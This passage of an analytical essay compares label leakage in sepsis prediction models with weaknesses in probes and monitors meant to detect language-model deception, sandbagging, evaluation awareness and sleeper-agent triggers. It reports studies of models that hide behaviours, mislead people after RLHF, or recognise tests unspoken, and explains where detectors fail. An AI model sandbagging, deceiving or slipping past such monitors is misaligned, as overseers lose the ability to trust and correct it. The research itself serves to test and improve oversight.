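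Predicting the measurements themselves reduces the circularity further. *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare* (2024) proposes long-term forecasting of clinical time series, and a worked example in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) shows how a diagnosis can follow from such forecasts. The example computes a SOFA score of 9 from both a patient's present values and the forecast values. Since the score has not changed and nobody suspects an infection, it concludes that the patient will not develop sepsis in the next 24 hours. The model doesn't have to learn the rule, because the rule is stated explicitly. It has to forecast measurements such as bilirubin, and the next day's laboratory results can show whether those forecasts were right.

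None of this shows whether Sepsis-3 identifies the patients who have sepsis. To test that, Schamoni and colleagues proposed taking labels instead from an electronic questionnaire in which the attending physicians recorded each day whether they judged a patient to have sepsis. Hagmann and Riezler report that these judgments agreed only weakly with the Sepsis-3 labels for the same patients, with a kappa coefficient of 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A model trained on the physicians' labels linked sepsis to *high* levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clotting. This link matches some other research on sepsis but contradicts SOFA, so a model that learned the SOFA rule could hardly have found it.

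A kappa of 0.34 shows that the physicians were not applying the rule themselves. It doesn't show whether they or the rule were right, although Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues (2022) sided with the physicians in the title of their paper, *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions in critical illness*. Physicians order antibiotics when they think a patient has sepsis, so their labels would be a circular check on a model that reads antibiotic orders, though a fairly independent one on a model that reads bilirubin.

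Doctors may also act before an early warning arrives. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centers, who read accounts based on eight real cases of sepsis. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. Eight cases is a small sample, and clinicians may suspect sepsis more readily when reading an account of it than when working on a busy ward. But if the figure is roughly right, a model that predicts Sepsis-3 six hours ahead will often alert doctors after they have started treatment.

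### The Epic Sepsis Model and doctors' orders

This happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American medical-records software company Epic Systems released in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model used a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and hospitals set it to alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially below what Epic had reported. At the threshold they studied, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

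Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The disagreement was partly about labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers conceded that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis, but said that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he thought were imprecise and had little clinical meaning. The codes also raise a problem of independence, because a billing code for sepsis reflects what the staff diagnosed and treated, and the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor's suspicion of sepsis would lead to both the code and the antibiotics, so the two would agree whether or not the model could detect sepsis by itself.

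Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. For example, a doctor might examine a feverish, confused patient at 10:00, suspect sepsis, and order a blood culture and antibiotics. At 10:20 the model recalculates its score, using the antibiotic order now in the record, and the alarm goes off. At 10:55 a laboratory result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. A validation that counts every score before 10:55 will credit the model with 35 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis before the alarm. The engineer's deception monitor would have the same fault if its inputs included the complaints that staff file when they distrust one of the agent's reports.

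The times in this example are realistic. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis by a combination of two official definitions. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. Where they ordered antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before. The researchers took the highest score the model gave each patient and varied only how late a score could count:

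| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The AUROC of 0.87 measures how well the model identified patients with sepsis at some point during their hospital stay. Hospitals wanted warning of cases their staff had not yet noticed, and for that purpose the model was little better than guessing. The AUROC fell to 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before the blood culture order, and to 0.61 when they counted only scores from before the first order for fluids. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, so this pattern is what one would expect if the model was detecting their suspicion.

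The orders do not explain the entire fall, because an earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data. The median record held 22 orders when treatment began and 79 when the patient met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 against 0.15 for Epic's model. If having less data hurt both models equally, it accounts for more than half of the fall in Epic's score, and reliance on doctors' orders accounts for the remaining 0.06. That assumption is crude, but the estimate suggests that the most quoted comparison, 0.62 against 0.47, overstates the leak. Even without orders, the comparison model did about as well as Epic's before the criteria were met, and slightly better before treatment.

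If slowly changing measurements had kept the test circular even when the model was forecasting, its AUROC before the criteria were met would have been close to 1. It was 0.62, although the model had both the measurements and some of the orders.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original regression with an ensemble of decision trees, used Sepsis-3 as its training label, and let each hospital system retrain the model on its own patients. Epic told researchers that 95 health care organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one as of August 2025.

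The largest test so far, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems and had favorable results. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so it doesn't seem to depend on doctors' orders as the old version did. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so most of its alarms were still false.

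But the labels could depend on the model's own alerts, a connection that the Michigan studies had not examined. The new model was live in all four systems, and staff saw its alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 those orders make an infection "suspected". If the patient also has failing organs, a false alarm can produce the label that confirms it. Personnel psychologists know the same problem from supervisors who rate an employee after seeing the employee's test score. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They point out that the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived, and that it replaced an older alarm in an otherwise unchanged routine. This makes *additional* contamination less likely, but it can't rule out contamination that already existed, since the old model had been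 sending alerts during the earlier period.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing clinicians its output. Its AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89, within the range from the live systems, so the high figures don't depend on alerts creating their own labels.

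Dutta and colleagues also scored the same predictions against two other definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 for the definition the US government uses to judge the quality of hospital care, and 0.85 for the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance. This is better evidence than a single figure for Sepsis-3, the definition they trained the model on, because a model that had learned only the peculiarities of one rule should do worse on the others. But the three definitions overlap. All count organ failure, and Sepsis-3 and the surveillance definition both require cultures and antibiotics, so they can't differ as much as three independent labels could.

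The silent study leaves open how much the new model's performance depends on orders that doctors place when they already suspect sepsis. Dutta and colleagues report that the AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they excluded scores from after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. That exclusion could hardly have changed the result, because they had defined the start of Sepsis-3 as the earliest qualifying culture or antibiotic and already stopped counting scores there. A lactate test is not part of that definition, so a doctor can order one earlier. When they excluded scores from after the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, which conflicts with the small drop in the four live systems. The exclusion may also have changed the mix of patients, since a measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Even so, 0.75 is far better than the old model's 0.47.

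The choice of which score to count can change the result just as much. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version in silent mode on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area, without retraining it for local patients. When they took the highest score in the 8 hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, the AUROC was 0.86. When they tested at each hour how well the current score predicted sepsis in the next 8 hours, and averaged the results, it was 0.62. The first method depends on knowing when sepsis will begin, which nobody on the ward knows in advance. With the second, the model's AUROC does not benefit from the fact that most cases occur soon after arrival. This may explain why other teams, who pooled predictions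 from all hours, got higher figures for individual predictions. Both analyses labeled cases using the definition that Epic had used to develop the model.

None of these large studies counted patients with untreated sepsis as cases. Under Sepsis-3, a patient who never receives a culture and antibiotics doesn't count as having sepsis, even if they are septic. An alarm would be most valuable for these patients, but the validation counts it as a false alarm and counts a missed case as a success. Wong and colleagues note that the accepted standard is physician review of the records by hand. That would be slow for 227,091 visits, but a team could do it for a sample.

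Hospitals could also measure whether fewer patients die, instead of relying on the label. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that reports such a benefit for Epic's model. It compared patients at one hospital before and after the hospital introduced the alerts, and the odds of dying from sepsis in the hospital fell by 44%. But the study identified sepsis patients by their billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis may diagnose it in milder cases. Counting more mild cases lowers the death rate among patients diagnosed with sepsis, even if the alerts save nobody.

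## Probes that read the instruction that produced the behaviour

Epic's first sepsis model could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, because its inputs included the doctor's orders. Monitors for language models can have a similar fault. Researchers who need examples of misbehaviour often get them by telling a model to misbehave, and that instruction is then part of the monitor's input.

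### How a linear probe works

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes several thousand numbers for every token, called *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property from these activations.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to recognize harmful requests, and the procedure is typical. Tsatsos ran 450 prompts labeled "safe" or "unsafe" through a model and recorded the activations at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens of each prompt. For the model Llama-3.1-8B, this turned each prompt into a vector x of 4,096 numbers. A logistic regression then found a weight for each number, so that a new prompt gets the score

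score = w · x + b

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. A simpler method skips the regression. It subtracts the average vector of the negative examples from the average vector of the positive ones, and scores a new example by how far it lies in that direction.

Probes began as a way of finding out what information a network holds, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned them into safety monitors. They are attractive as monitors because the model already computes its activations, and a linear probe adds very little computation. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) tested a linear probe with 5,377 parameters on a model with 27 billion. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) recommends using probes as a first filter that passes doubtful cases to a slower language-model monitor.

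### Labels made by instruction

Suppose the engineer with the server agent wants a probe for deceptive reports. She needs hundreds of labeled jobs, but real deception is rare and hard to confirm. So she runs 500 jobs in which she uses the system prompt (the operator's instructions, which come before everything else) to tell the agent to hide its failed commands. She runs another 500 without that prompt, then labels the first 500 "deceptive" and the rest "honest".

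Researchers have a good reason to label responses by the instruction that produced them. Take *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.3-70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It got 58.6% right, but only 15.6% when the system prompt told it to get as many wrong as possible. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model was clearly following the instruction. But a single wrong answer is weak evidence of sandbagging, because the model also got about 41% wrong without that instruction, so researchers have to rely on the prompt to decide which answers to label as sandbagging.

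However, the activations also contain information about the instruction. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 20 system prompts in 17 models. The prompts fell into five categories, such as personas, formatting rules and safety rules, and a linear classifier could identify a prompt's category from the activations at every layer. This included the safety prompts, which barely changed how the models processed a query. A probe may therefore detect an instruction that has had little effect on what the model does.

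The engineer's probe could score well on her data by detecting the sentence about failed commands. Held-out jobs would not reveal this if they used the same two prompts. She could avoid the problem by keeping the prompt the same for both labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a data set that does this. Each combination of system prompt and user message has both a truthful and a dishonest answer, so the prompt alone can't predict the label.

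### Removing the textual evidence

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, measured how much probes depend on such clues in three settings: sandbagging, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. When the researchers filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and the model's written reasoning, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the setting. Such filtering is already standard in tests of monitors that read a model's output.

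Even if researchers filter out the activations at the instruction's tokens, activations at later tokens may still carry information about the instruction, because the model has already processed it. A stricter test needs a model that misbehaves without any instruction, so the researchers trained *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a fault so that detection methods can be tested on them. These models showed the behavior without stating it in their outputs. The AUROC on them was 0.51 for sandbagging, against 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation, and 0.58 for bias, against 0.74.

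A simple model gives a rough idea of how much the text contributed. Suppose misbehavior shifts the activations by a vector m, and the revealing text shifts them by a vector t at right angles to m, with the same amount of random noise in every direction. If the two always occur together in training, a mean-difference probe points along m + t. In test data with both, the positive and negative examples lie |m + t| apart along that direction. Without the text, they lie |m|²/|m + t| apart. Dividing the second distance by the first gives

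|m|² / (|m|² + |t|²) = Φ⁻¹(AUROC without the text) / Φ⁻¹(AUROC with the text)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The left side is the share of the probe's squared length that comes from misbehavior. It works out at 2% for sandbagging and 31% for bias. In the same model, a probe pointing along m alone would have reached 0.64 on the biased organism, so the text in the training data also made the probe worse at its job. The network that learned to rely on patent citations had the same problem.

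These percentages depend on the assumption that misbehavior leaves the same trace in an organism as in a model following an instruction, which may be false. Training also changes a model's activations, and that alone could make a probe fail, though Tsatsos's results suggest it needn't. Probes trained on four base models lost at most 0.015 of AUROC when applied unchanged to later versions of those models, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But those probes looked for harmful requests, which are in the prompt whichever version of the model processes it. Sandbagging that comes from training might work quite differently inside the model from sandbagging on request. Uncertainty about whether organisms really have the fault their builders intended also affects deception detectors.

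An AUROC of 0.51 still means the earlier 0.89 did not predict how well a probe would detect uninstructed sandbagging, which is the kind that worries evaluators.

### When a monitor may use the text

A monitor that reads revealing text can still be useful. If a customer's system prompt tells a model to favor one group of job applicants, that prompt will be there when the monitor runs, so detecting it helps. The engineer's sentence about failed commands is different because no operator would put it in a real system prompt. Written reasoning falls in between. A monitor can use it when the model writes down what it is doing, but a model may misbehave without writing that down.

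Even where the text is legitimate evidence, the operator should ask what the probe adds to a program that reads the same text. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that activations are a fixed function of the model's input. Anyone with the complete input, the model and unlimited computing power could compute all the information the probe gets from them. The advantage a probe can offer is practical, because the model has already partly interpreted the text.

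Gao's comparisons show that adding activations to a text-only classifier can help. On a set of high-stakes conversations, it raised AUROC only from 0.940 to 0.957, but with false alarms kept below 5%, the share of high-stakes cases caught rose from 38% to 64%. In a test of agents exposed to malicious instructions hidden in tool results, adding activations gave no clear benefit. One probe in that test had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases when false alarms were kept below 5%.

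The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier also depends on the test set. Tsatsos used prompts written in contrasting pairs, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", so alarming words appeared in both harmless and harmful prompts. On these, the probes beat the classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts matched probes at detecting malicious requests.

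### Probes for evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. Developers want to detect it because a model that recognizes a test may behave better on it than in ordinary use. They usually look for statements about testing in the model's written reasoning, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when asked afterwards, it identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

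Nguyen and colleagues tried to read a model's awareness of being evaluated directly from its activations. They built their most successful probe from 203 questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", each paired once with "yes" and once with "no". They subtracted the average activations at the "no" answers from those at the "yes" answers. The two versions of each question differed only in the answer, and A and B stood for "yes" equally often, so the "yes" and "no" examples had the same format.

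To check the probe, Nguyen and colleagues took "evaluation" prompts from mathematics and science benchmarks, and "deployment" prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and Alpaca, a set of short instructions. Benchmark questions tend to be neat and self-contained, and many have lettered options. People chatting with an assistant rarely write like that. A probe that detected only tidy formatting could tell many of these prompts apart, so good accuracy would be only weak evidence that the probe detects evaluation awareness. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that the real requests it misclassified included mathematics questions resembling a benchmark.

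The team compared the probe with two cruder methods, prompt length and a count of special characters. On prompts from a situational-awareness benchmark, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, against 0.584 for length and 0.598 for special characters. Those two features are therefore unlikely to explain the probe's score on this set, but the multiple-choice format still could, because neither baseline detects it. The team reported no such comparison for the other prompts. They had also used the benchmark set to choose the best of 80 layers, so the 0.816 is somewhat inflated, as happens when brain-imaging researchers choose and test a region on the same scans.

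### Separating format from context

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation by varying format and context separately. Devbunova trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' requests of similar length. A second language model then rewrote real requests as benchmark items, for example by turning a question into a multiple-choice problem. For evaluation prompts in a casual format, Devbunova used opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogues. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as "evaluation":

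| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100% |
| Real requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on the usual contrast had learned to respond to the requests' template rather than their style. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on the probe.

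Devbunova takes the last column as a sign that a probe can learn context once the training data separates it from format. I am more cautious about that column because the labels came from each prompt's source. The second probe was tested on a random fifth of the same four groups, so it could have succeeded by learning what lines from that dialogue benchmark look like. I also doubt that a model should regard such a line as a test, since an isolated remark from a conversation gives it no reason to.

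The 94.5% figure is similarly ambiguous. A model that receives a multiple-choice question may well "think" it is taking a test, even if the question began as a real request, because the format is a reasonable clue. A probe for evaluation awareness should respond when the model has picked up on that clue, but we can't tell whether it has from the source of the prompt alone.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used different training prompts but the same kind of label. Its probes were built from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the probe at the best layer separated WildChat conversations from an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7, but those two sources also differ in format and subject. Within the honesty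 benchmark, where every prompt had the same source, the probe's scores barely correlated with whether the models mentioned being evaluated (correlations were below 0.19). This is weak evidence against the probes, because at least 93.9% of the models' responses didn't mention evaluation, and the models may have recognized tests without mentioning it.

### Labels for individual prompts

Donnelly and colleagues wanted to label each prompt by whether the model had recognized a test. They trained a model organism from Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized one, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. The symbol depended on more than the prompt's format. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it appeared in 5.0% of answers normally and in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. When the system prompt stated that it was not an evaluation,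 the rate fell below 1% on every prompt set they tried.

They then tested ten probes within each of four sets of prompts, so that telling one source from another could not raise a probe's score. The four probes built from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these, which used the same 16 pairs as Heidari and colleagues, scored 0.477 on WildChat. The best of the other six, which the team had trained on reasoning where the original model mentioned a test, had a median of 0.661.

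The 16-pair probe did score 0.931 on one set, the BBH reasoning problems. But every BBH prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973. Someone who tested the probe only on BBH would have concluded that it worked very well.

The new label also has weaknesses. The team trained the organism with benchmark prompts as examples of when to use the symbol and WildChat prompts as examples of when not to, so the symbol may partly reflect the prompts' format. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, far more often than on the safety benchmarks. The probes also came from the original model and might have stopped working after the extra training. But that can't fully explain the 16-pair probe's result, because adding its direction to the organism's activations raised the share of HarmBench answers with the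 symbol from 5.0% to 40.8%. The direction could still push the organism toward the symbol, but the position of the organism's activations along it didn't reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

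## Deception detectors tested on models built to deceive

A probe tested on model organisms can't score well by detecting an instruction to misbehave, but the labels are correct only if training produced the intended fault in each organism. This is hard to establish for deception, because a model can learn to say something false without believing it is false.

### Probes for sleeper agents

A *sleeper agent* is a model trained to behave well until a trigger appears in its prompt. Anthropic tested probes on several of them in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. It answered questions on other subjects normally with either year in the prompt.

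The researchers built a mean-difference probe from two short texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answered "no" in one (the positive example) and "yes" in the other. The probe used activations from a middle layer at the last token of a text, so it could score a new prompt before the model wrote anything. The scores separated prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from other questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUROCs above 0.99.

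The researchers labeled a test prompt positive if it asked for code and gave the year as 2024. Neither training text mentioned a year or any code, so the probe's design did not guarantee that it would agree with these labels. When the researchers applied the same method to a model without the sleeper training, it failed to separate the positive prompts from the rest. The test is therefore partly independent of the probe's design, unlike one in which a researcher trains and tests a probe on the same instruction.

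The non-coding prompts also tested whether the probe detected only the year. Such a probe would give every 2024 prompt the same high score. If half of the non-coding prompts gave that year, its AUROC against them would be 0.75. Anthropic calculated false alarms separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reported the worse result, so the year alone can't explain the AUROC of 0.993.

The meaning of the question mattered less than one might expect. Questions that had a definite answer but nothing to do with danger gave AUROCs of up to 0.987. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. Picking the best direction inflates that figure, as in the brain-imaging studies, but no direction could easily have scored so high unless the two kinds of prompt were very far apart in the model's activations. They were far apart, and among coding prompts the presence of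 the trigger was the largest single source of variation in some middle layers.

Anthropic cautioned that the signal may be this strong because of how the researchers inserted the behavior. They had trained the model on many examples in which a small cue decided between two opposite behaviors, which could well produce a prominent internal switch. A model that became deceptive in some other way might have no such switch. So although the probe is independent of the trigger's wording, it still depends on the training that made the trigger work, and its score of 0.993 doesn't measure how well it would do on a model not trained this way.

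*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied misleading behavior that nobody had planted. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. After this training, the model was no better at its tasks, but people with a few minutes to check its answers accepted wrong ones more often, with false-positive rates rising by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming. Probing, which works on models with planted triggers, did not generalize to these answers. The probes may have failed, or the model may not have known its answers were wrong, in which case a deception detector should not have flagged them.

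### Three other explanations for a "deceptive" example

In the Google DeepMind paper *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss testing detectors for *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Such tests require examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks these examples, because behavior labeled "deceptive" often has another plausible explanation.

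A model's apparent deception may be a conditioned response. A dog can learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, and its owner may wrongly believe that it needs to relieve itself. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when the owner is plainly skeptical, it is probably repeating what has worked before, without considering what the owner believes. Smith and colleagues give the similar case of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, which it could do without wanting Alice to believe anything. They raise the same doubt about the sleeper agents.

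The model may also be role-playing. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has covered up an incident there. The President then asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the reply as a scene from a novel, including a description of its own rigid posture. MASK's rule would label this dishonest, although a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question may have prompted that guess, so the guess is weaker evidence of role-playing than the style of the reply.

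Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then said it was Qwen and was very hard to talk out of the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. A researcher who knows the model is Gemini would label the claim a lie, but the model may have been sincerely mistaken.

Labels like these can favor the wrong detector. Suppose a test set has 100 transcripts labeled "deceptive", of which 60 are role-play and 40 are real deception. A perfect deception detector would flag 40% of them, while a program that detects only role-play would flag 60% and score higher, despite missing every real case.

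Some deception probes respond to features other than deception. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested deception probes on honest text that resembles deception, such as open sarcasm, actors rehearsing deceptive lines, and translations of such lines. The probes often produced many false alarms. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one family of probes detected whether the model was working under a deceptive prompt rather than whether it had deceived anyone. The paper suggests using such probes to monitor intent.

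In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the instruction pairs used to train probes capture deceptive intent. They found that the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. I don't think these results can separate intent from instruction. If a model has deceptive intent only when a prompt tells it to deceive, a probe that detects the instruction will produce the same scores as one that detects the intent.

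### Ways around the labeling problem

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around the problem and conclude that none is enough alone. Each is more useful the more it lets a researcher label an example without first guessing what the model believes.

One option is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, and an investigator can check for them in a suspect model's answers to follow-up questions. Smith and colleagues object that the label still depends on what the model believes, so role-play and changed beliefs cause the same problems as before. The objection is weaker when the model has the facts in its context. If the server agent receives an error message and then reports that the command succeeded, the log is enough to label the report, as long as the agent took in the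 message. But a detector of known falsehoods would miss a report that misleads by omission.

Researchers can also take labels from the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A model that writes "I will hide this from the user" leaves little doubt that it intends to deceive. But this method labels deception as honest when the model doesn't write it down. A program that only searches the reasoning for such sentences would score perfectly, and a better detector would lose points for each unwritten case it caught. Smith and colleagues consider these labels sound for the models of 2025, which struggled to carry out complex plans without writing them down, but not a lasting solution.

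A third approach is to train a known belief into a model. Researchers have done this by training models on many documents that treat an invented fact as true. The training doesn't always instill the belief, so they still have to check whether the model holds it, using the same methods they would use on any other model. Training the model to hide the belief makes checking harder, because it removes the behavior that would have confirmed the belief. Smith and colleagues see some promise in beliefs that affect other answers, such as a belief about the user's gender.

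One advantage of studying naturally occurring deception in agents is that their actions provide evidence about what they knew, such as when an agent deletes a file and then denies it. A chatbot only produces text, so when it contradicts itself there is often no way to tell which statement it believes. Natural cases have more possible explanations than planned ones, though, and many may be habits the model picked up in training.

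A detector trained on simple cases may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could confirm it without examples of strategic deception, and a developer would want confirmation before halting a deployment because of an alarm.

### Thirteen organisms with verified beliefs

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute combined several of these approaches in *Did you lie?*. They count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false when making it. They tested four detectors, first on models prompted to lie and then on models trained to lie.

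For the prompted lies, they used trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then asked the same questions under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty or one of 64 that encouraged lying, which gave about 5,000 examples. They ran this test on 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. The detectors work as follows:

- An LLM judge (GPT-5.5 Pro) reads the transcript, including the chain of thought but not the system prompt, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
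- The "Apollo" probe follows a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. It learns from statements of fact under honest and deceptive instructions, then averages its score over the tokens of an answer.
- The "Did-You-Lie" probe uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when someone asks whether its last message was a lie.
- The "unrelated questions" classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model favors "yes" or "no".

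Cooney and colleagues mainly report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing would score 0.5. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

Each model trained to lie had one of seven hidden behaviors. Some assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. Others made up citations when answering questions about AI safety. The mathematics sandbaggers answered mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in other languages. For each behavior, the team trained one version of each of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. They dropped one of the 14 resulting models because it did not lie consistently enough, which left 13.

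To make each organism, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behavior, then ran the original model with that prompt on about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. A second model lightly edited the transcripts. The researchers then removed the system prompt from the transcripts and trained the original model on them. They had prompted the model to reason openly about the hidden behavior and deny it only in the final answer, so the organisms learned to do both.

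The researchers verified the beliefs in two ways. They discarded every transcript in which the chain of thought showed no clear sign of the belief, and they gave some of the organisms new tasks where the belief mattered but nobody asked about it. For example, a user asks for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", where the verb form depends on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms built from the older Qwen model acted on the trained belief in 60% of such tasks, and those built from the newer one did so in 78%. The mathematics sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions.

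These checks were stricter than earlier ones. The team surveyed seven existing families of organisms and found limited evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of one set had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging." Many of the older organisms were built from Llama-3.3-70B, which gives unreliable reports about itself. Without any training in deception, it reported each of four hidden behaviors on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the two Qwen models. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of such tests, had found detectors close to chance in many settings, either because the detectors failed or because some of the models weren't lying.

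### How far the detectors fell

The three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on the trained liars. The table gives median scores:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
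| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

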